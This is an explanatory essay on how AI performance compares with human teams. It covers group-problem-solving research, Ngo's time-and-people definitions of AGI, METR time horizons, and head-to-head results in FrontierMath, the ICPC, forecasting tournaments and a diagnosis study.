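An early experiment seemed to show that groups solve problems better than individuals. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four students. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%), while the individuals solved 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw thought discussion had helped the groups.

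Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how much of groups' advantage over individuals could be due simply to having more people. They took the individual success rate on each puzzle, p, and used 1 − (1 − p)⁴ to predict how often a group of four would contain at least one person who could solve it.

| Puzzle | Individuals | Predicted for groups of four | Actual groups |
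|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 14% | 46% | 60% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% | 33% | 40% |

The groups did better than predicted on all three puzzles, but with only five groups, chance could explain the difference on every puzzle but the second. Lorge and Solomon then tried a model in which a puzzle has two stages that different people can solve. For the first puzzle, they assumed that 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four would then succeed 61% of the time, close to the actual 60%. They had chosen some of these percentages to fit the result, so the model shows only that pooling abilities could explain it. Their simpler formula is still a useful check on claims about teamwork, since a group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who knows the answer.

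Later comparisons were less kind to groups. The psychologist Ivan Steiner summarized the problem in 1972 as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

where potential productivity is what the members' abilities would allow, and process losses come from poor coordination and weak motivation. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, recalls that as a student he was surprised to find no term for process gains. He came to accept that experiments gave no support for adding one, because nominal groups usually beat interacting ones. He then wondered if groups might do better outside the laboratory. But when he and his colleagues studied 33 real work groups, including airline crews, prison guards and top managers, only about four were effective.

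Those 33 groups were not a random sample. Hackman found that teams tend to be either very good or very bad, depending largely on how managers set them up. He also thought that how long people had worked together mattered. In one study of airline crews, tired pilots who had flown together did significantly better than rested pilots who had not. He added that 73% of the accidents in a US database happened on a crew's first day together, but this is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all flights were first-day flights.

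Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described a process loss of this kind in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wrote that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, because the existing programmers have to stop and train the new ones, and more people have to keep each other informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 50 people have 1,225. Brooks based his rule on experience rather than an experiment, and it applies less to work that people can split into separate pieces.

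The best evidence on when groups help comes from a much larger experiment. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. For every group that worked together, the researchers drew the same number of people from those who had worked alone, forming a "nominal group". They then compared the real group's performance with that of a random member and the best member of the nominal group.

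Interacting groups beat a randomly chosen member on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best member on only 5. The clearest predictor of success was whether a task had an answer that people could verify. For example, groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral dilemmas. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best member's to 60% better.

Even this comparison depends on the scoring rule. On a task that involved thinking of ways to categorize food, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group, which is a set of people who work alone and whose ideas are then pooled. If three people working alone each had ten ideas, with no duplicates, they would have 30 in total, so a group with 16 ideas would outscore each person but fall short of the total. Earlier researchers compared groups with the pooled total and concluded that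 brainstorming in groups produces fewer ideas.

The tasks were short and needed little training, so the results may not apply to a surgical team or an engineering department, where no single member could do the whole job. For general puzzles, though, beating the best of several people is often harder for an AI than beating the same number of people working together.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

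*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reported that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This would let a tester measure a team on a few tasks and predict its results on others. In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In another, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with the usual 30–50% for individual intelligence tests.

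Woolley and colleagues called this factor c. In the first study, it correlated at 0.52 with how well a group later played checkers against a computer. Members' intelligence correlated only weakly with c, at 0.15 for the average member and 0.19 for the most intelligent one. Groups tended to have a higher c if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and a lower c if a few people did most of the talking.

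Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Credé and Howardson reanalyzed data from six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples in *g versus c*. Woolley and her collaborators found the factor in every attempt, but all attempts by independent researchers failed partly or completely. The correlation between c and performance on a separate task averaged 0.26 across 857 groups, half the figure for checkers.

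The split between the two camps casts doubt on the general factor but does not prove that it is an artifact. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably, and the independent ones gave groups only three to five tasks, which makes a general factor harder to find. It is equally unclear how much the members' own intelligence matters. Rowe and colleagues found almost no correlation between average IQ and group performance (0.06) in the studies they could use, whereas three earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28. *High-performing teams* cites work by Bates and Gupta in which average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

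A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), covered 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how well people collaborated, followed by their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley used a dataset of the same size and now favor a more complicated model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

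Even if c is real, it only ranks groups against other groups, so a high c does not mean that a group would beat its best member or an AI. Until researchers agree on what predicts a team's performance, testers can only find out how a team would do on a benchmark by giving that benchmark to a team.

### What a team baseline should report

A reader can interpret a human team's score only if the tester reports at least the following:

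- **Size.** This means the number of people who worked on each answer, not the number in the whole study.
- **Expertise.** This includes whether the team covers every field in the test, and whether its members have worked together before.
- **Time.** Three people who work for two hours each use two hours on the clock but six hours of labor.
- **Tools.** A team with a search engine, a calculator or an AI assistant is a different comparator from one with pencil and paper.
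- **Communication.** People may talk freely, exchange only written messages or have no contact at all.
- **Incentives.** Payment can affect how long people persist, as in the ARC-AGI-3 study, and paying each member separately may discourage them from helping each other.
- **Combining rule.** The tester should say who or what chose the final answer. If a problem counts as solved when any of several teams solves it, as in one of the figures Epoch AI gave for its FrontierMath competition, the teams themselves form a nominal group.

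The AI and the humans should also get the same number of attempts, with the same feedback after each failure. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt and a team has a 50% chance. If the attempts are independent, the model has an 83% chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts (its pass@5), which looks much better than the team's 50%. With five attempts, the team would score 97%. Real attempts are not independent, so both would gain less than this, but the team would probably still be ahead. If the team may submit only one answer, the AI should have to choose one of its answers to submit.

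## How do working time and number of people enter the definition?

A definition of AGI can specify how many humans the AI is compared with and how long they have to do a task. Richard Ngo's definition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* has a parameter for each. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. Under this definition, there is no single point at which AI becomes AGI, and a system could be a 1-minute AGI long before it became a 1-hour AGI.

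### From one second to one year

Ngo gives examples for six lengths of time.

| Time the experts have | Tasks at which the AI must beat them |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognizing objects in images, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Taking an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
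| One month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, becoming proficient in a new field |
| One year | "Basically everything" |

Ngo uses time because he thinks it is very hard to stay coherent over a long task, even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from anything in its training data. Long tasks also provide less training data, because each attempt takes more computing power and more real time. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs, and that 1-hour AGIs were a couple of years away.

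The scale works best if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for AI. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments. He wrote that AI might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but he thought a month of original research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, was forever beyond language models. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise predict.

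### Adding people

A t-AGI only has to beat experts working alone. To define superhuman performance, Ngo adds a number of people, n. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. This definition is stricter even when n is 1, because a 1-day AGI has to beat most experts, while a (1 day, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual.

Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Such a system could outdo anything that all of humanity, roughly 8 billion people in 2023, could achieve by working together for a year, the longest time on his scale. A 1-year AGI might fall far short of this, because thousands of people together can do things that no individual could, such as run a national railway.

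One commenter objected that 8 billion people cannot practically collaborate on a task. The Apollo program employed about 400,000 people at its peak, which is 0.005% of 8 billion. Large groups also lose output to poor coordination, so everyone on Earth might do worse at many problems than the best thousand people. The standard is as demanding as Ngo intends only if the group may organize itself as well as possible, including by leaving most members idle. Nobody can run such a test, so (1 year, 8 billion) is useful mainly for picturing superintelligence.

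Time and people are also not interchangeable. Ten people working for one day can do different things from one person working for ten days, even though both supply ten days of labor.

| Job | Ten people, one day | One person, ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Translate ten manuals that take a day each | All ten | All ten |
| Fix ten faults that take a day each, when each fault only shows up after the previous one is fixed | One | All ten |
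| Check a hospital's plans for problems in ten specialist fields | All ten, with one specialist per field | Few, unless the person can learn the other fields |

An AI could beat the team over one day but lose to the individual at fixing the faults, or beat the individual over ten days but lose to the team at checking the hospital's plans.

Most projects are a mixture. Suppose a job takes one person W days, and a share s of the work has to happen in sequence. With n equally able people, the job takes at least

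W × (s + (1 − s) / n) days

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If W is 10 and s is 20%, ten people need at least 2.8 days, and even a million people need 2 days. The formula ignores the time people spend explaining their work to each other. It also limits what (1 year, 8 billion) covers. If a project would take one person 100 years and only 2% of it is sequential, the whole world would still need two years.

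### Splitting up long projects

Ngo stops at one year because he thinks longer projects can "almost always" be split into parts that do not require an overview of the whole. His example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles worked on for about seven years, mostly alone. The finished proof divides into steps that other mathematicians could check separately. Ken Ribet had already completed one part before Wiles began, by proving that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves.

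But this division was much clearer once the proof existed. Wiles first had to work out which steps would lead to the result, which required understanding how they fitted together. When a reviewer found a gap in 1993, Wiles needed about another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. A manager who wanted to divide the work in 1986 could not have listed the parts. Ngo's claim is therefore more convincing for projects with a known plan, such as building a bridge, than for research.

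Planning a project may be harder for AI models than carrying out its parts. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A person could divide such a project into smaller tasks for the model, but would then be doing some of the hardest work.

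Another commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that learning can take more than a year. Someone who wants to become a surgeon cannot divide the training among ten friends. An AI might be able to do every existing profession but be unable to learn a new one, and people would then still have an advantage. Ngo's one-month level includes becoming proficient in a new field, but proficiency is much less than a surgeon's expertise.

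### Learning before the clock starts

Prior learning is also a problem for very short tasks. Ed Witten's one-second answers about string theory draw on decades of study, and Byrnes gave a similar example from his own work. He had spent a month or two working out how a new type of lidar would perform. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the advantages and disadvantages, even if the question had never come up before, because he had already done most of the thinking during those weeks.

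Byrnes suggested that the human should start the task knowing only things written several times on the internet. Ngo preferred to count the learning as part of the task, so matching Byrnes's work on the lidar would require a 1-month AGI.

Ngo's answer is hard to apply consistently. If all learning counts, a surgeon's one-hour operation is a task of more than ten years. Ngo clearly does not intend this, because he classes diagnosing a patient as a one-hour task. A tester could instead allow general professional training and count only the time spent on the particular problem. The tester would then exclude medical school but count the weeks Byrnes spent with the lidar. Some cases would still be unclear, including Witten's, because he has spent most of his career on a few related problems.

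### The AI's own time and computing power

Ngo limits the humans' time, but not the AI's time or the number of copies of it that run. He suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that the AI needs, but he expects that this fraction will almost always be negligible once AI can do a task at all.

This is reasonable for work that takes a person a few hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster when they succeed. It is less reasonable for a scarce or expensive system. Suppose an AI needs 1% of the world's computing power for a whole day to beat an expert at a one-day task. It qualifies as a 1-day AGI, but the world can run only 100 copies at once, which could do less work than a company with 200 employees. Computing power matters even more when n is large, because the AI is then compared with far more human labor. One commenter proposed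 adding the AI's power consumption in watts and its running time to Ngo's pair of numbers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of how difficult the tasks are. It is not the length of time the model works. The calculation has four steps:

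1. **Choose the tasks.** METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success that a computer can check.
2. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take one hour and four hours, it is a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
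3. **Test the model.** The model attempts each task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the probability is 0.8, which works out as h / 4^(1/β).

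The two horizons can differ widely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 1.5 hours for 80%. Both figures fit a curve with β = 2/3. On that curve, a model has a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds or less. The 44-second figure is only a rough illustration, because METR does not report 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to small errors.

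A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Horizons in late 2026

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

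In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "about a week" is more suitable than an exact number of hours.

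Progress on work that a computer cannot check is harder to measure and seems to be slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In the same month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

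So a one-week horizon does not make GPT-6 Astra a 1-week AGI. Ngo requires a system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while METR's figure is for a 50% success rate on tasks in a few technical fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This favors Byrnes's side of the argument about one-month tasks, since a single value of t would hide most of that variation.

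METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. They resemble tasks that a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on AI performance inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, he put the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

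These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from an index of other benchmarks, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But the gap is probably real, since OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

The human times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

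A factor of 2.3 partly supports Ngo's view that the exact choice of experts matters little. His levels are much further apart than that, even if a day means eight working hours, so using a somewhat faster expert would rarely change a system's level. The choice matters much more when comparing two models with horizons of, say, 20 and 35 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

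### Why a long horizon is not evidence about teams

METR deliberately does not count work that is easy to share as one long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

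A horizon therefore measures the length of a task that one person could do, not the total labor in a team project. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, with β = 2/3 as before, and a project consists of ten four-hour parts. The total labor is also 40 hours, but the AI's chance of completing the project need not be 50%. On the curve, it has an 82% chance of completing each part. If it gets one attempt at each part and successes are independent, it has only a 14% chance of completing all ten. If it gets three independent attempts at each part and a reliable check identifies any success, that chance rises to 95%.

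The 95% figure is too optimistic because real attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's consistent successes and failures show. The calculation also assumes that someone has already divided up the project and that the parts fit together. In a human team, the ten parts might need ten kinds of expertise, and the members might have to renegotiate the plan when one of them finds a problem. METR's timings of individuals don't measure how well a team would do this.

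### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which AI could greatly surpass people:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, across many general fields.
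- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Making a mind faster resembles giving one person more time, while collective intelligence resembles adding people. A mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human's does 10,000 years of thinking in one year. On a problem that has to be solved in sequence, it would have a huge advantage over 8 billion people who have only a year. But those people can supply up to 8 billion years of labor, so they could still do better on a job that splits into billions of small, separate parts. Speed alone might therefore not be enough for a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Bostrom says collective intelligence is best at problems that divide into parts people can work on in parallel and check independently.

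Quality has no counterpart in Ngo's t or n. Bostrom compares it with the difference between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years to work on Fermat's last theorem would not prove it, and there could be problems that no number of people would ever solve. Ngo's scale cannot measure how good an AI is at such problems, because the human group would fail however large n and t were. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would in this sense be the most capable of the three forms, although any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

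## What happened when AI was compared with human teams?

Few tests have compared AI directly with people working together. Most of them are contests in mathematics, programming or forecasting, because contests already have fixed problems, a time limit and a way to check the answers.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Most teams were about half exceptional undergraduates and half subject experts, such as people with a PhD in the field. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Members could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

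Epoch AI gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark.

| | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one attempt at each problem | 22% | 5 |
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

o4-mini's lead over the average team was about 0.6 of a problem. With only 23 problems, a score of 22% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a 3-point lead means very little. Teams generally solved between three and six problems, so the best teams did better than o4-mini. The model solved no problem that all eight teams had missed.

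The eight teams largely solved the same problems. Between them they solved only eight problems but produced about 35 correct answers, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight. If every team had a 19% chance of solving each problem, and their successes were independent, at least one team would have solved about 81% of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸), or about 19. A ninth team with similar training would probably have added little.

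Eight of the 23 problems needed no more than an undergraduate background. Going by Epoch's percentages, o4-mini solved about four of these and the teams together solved six. On the other 15, which called for specialist knowledge, the model solved one and the teams solved two.

Sixteen of the problems were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had specialists in all four fields. Epoch therefore thinks the average of 19% underestimates what a properly staffed team would score. It considers 35% too generous because that figure allows the humans up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Its own estimate for these 23 problems is 20–30%.

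The prizes may also have lowered the teams' scores, which were published as the percentage of problems solved. Teams competed for the prizes on points, earning two for a specialist problem, one for a general problem, and a bonus point for each subject in which they got anything right. A team that wanted the $1,000 first prize therefore had a reason to spend time on hard problems in several fields, even if it could have solved more problems by choosing easier ones.

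Epoch also tried to estimate how the teams would have done on the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so it reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same method gives o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. Epoch suspects that the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for their level. If the method overestimates the teams' scores by the same proportion, the corrected scores are about 15% and 27%.

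More time would have raised the human scores. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favorite problem.

FrontierMath scores have since risen far above all these estimates. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so some of the 23 in the competition may have been faulty. The competition's problems came from Tiers 1–3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally hard problems.

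There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's models had an advantage on FrontierMath because the company paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4, though Anthropic has no such access.

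Current models would almost certainly beat all eight of the 2025 teams under the same conditions. A larger team of specialists with several weeks to work would be much harder to beat. Epoch says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The people who wrote the problems, each answering their own, would together score close to 100%, apart from the mistakes Epoch later corrected.

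### The ICPC World Finals

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve about a dozen problems. Teammates have to agree on who works on which problem and who uses the computer, so their score reflects the time they lose to coordinating. The 2025 World Finals had 139 teams and 12 problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025).

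An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, a figure given in *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it in second place. (The combined time adds up how far into the contest each correct solution arrived, plus 20 minutes for every rejected attempt at a problem the team went on to solve. It only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.)

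The AI systems and the students worked under similar conditions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system received the same PDF of problems as the students, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official judge. VentureBeat points out that the AI systems did not formally compete. Google's system ran remotely and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access, a company researcher told Willison (2025).

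OpenAI's system used GPT-5, which solved 11 problems, and an experimental model, which solved the last one on its ninth submission. The eight rejected attempts would have added 160 minutes to the system's time, but it would still have placed first because no human team solved all 12. GPT-5 alone would have tied with St. Petersburg on problems solved, and their ranking would have depended on time.

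This is a stricter comparison than the FrontierMath average, since the AI had to beat the best of 139 teams. But only students can enter, so the winners are not necessarily the three best programmers in the world. A team can also type only one program at a time, while copies of a model can work on all 12 problems at once, and the contest rules do not account for computing power.

In 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human at AtCoder, another leading programming contest, according to The Decoder. People enter that contest alone, so the result is not evidence of how AI compares with teams.

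### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison, because organizers can pool forecasts from people and AI systems by the same rule. The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs (bots) and ten professional forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 2026. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

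For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median of the ten professionals' probabilities. It does the same for ten bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. Metaculus calls both groups teams, but since it combines their separate forecasts by a formula, each is scored as a nominal group. It then compares the two medians on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

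100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. For example, if the bots gave 45% to the actual outcome and the professionals gave 55%, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Average score of the bots |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
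| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In 2024 and 2025 the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals, but by the spring of 2026 they had nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). These results don't prove that the two sides are equally good. The spring result, from 99 questions, had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest advantage.

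The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, a difference the spring average doesn't show.

Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot in the spring, and four of them did in the summer. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the comparison of pooled forecasts. Pooling seems to help the bots, up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the pooled professionals, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the forecasts worse, and in the summer a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The single bot's score is therefore the relevant one for judging whether one AI can match ten professionals, and it is less impressive than the headline result.

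The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent news. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

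People have criticized this baseline as both too strong and too weak. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, since the median is usually more accurate than any particular member. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the baseline is too weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute has to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with models on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

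Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the baseline is consistent with the reader's objection. The superforecasters' predictions were pooled, but the forecasters didn't discuss them with each other. A system that matches their median has therefore matched a nominal group, and might still do worse than the same people working as a team.

Another problem is that forecasters can see the market price on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That price is already a good estimate of the probability. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system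 and the superforecaster median came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore mainly show that both stayed close to a good market price.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Results from other contests suggest the same conclusion. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thought it was still unclear how well this would carry over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change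 the chances of a stock market crash.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that imitated a team with doctors working alone. The Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the results. If the published case does not mention a test, the model invents a plausible result, so that missing results do not reveal which tests matter.

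Microsoft's system had one model play five roles: keeping a list of likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, tracking costs and checking for errors. The comparison group was generalist doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors working alone | 20% | $2,963 |
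| o3, a single OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing the panel, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 playing the panel, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the gap between the AI and the doctors remained without the panel. In its economical setting, the panel was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, but it cut the cost by more than two-thirds. The panel helped some other models more, and the average gain across several developers' models was 11 points. One model played all five roles, so the same gaps in its knowledge would affect each role, and their opinions were not independent.

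The main criticism of the study is that the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, as a doctor with a puzzling patient normally would. Microsoft replied that it wanted a fair comparison with unaided human ability. That is a reasonable way to compare one doctor's knowledge with one model's, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI would beat a hospital department.

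Pooling the doctors' answers would probably not have been enough to close the gap. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of a correct diagnosis, at least one would be right 67% of the time. Passing 80% would take eight doctors, and somebody would still have to recognize the right answer. Specialists with access to references might do much better than these generalists, but the study did not test them.

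The cases came with a kind of team baseline. Each has a published diagnosis that clinicians and pathologists reached with real tests and often plenty of time, so their score on these cases is 100% by definition. The cases also exclude ordinary patients with nothing seriously wrong, so the study cannot measure how often the AI would diagnose a rare disease in a patient who didn't have it.

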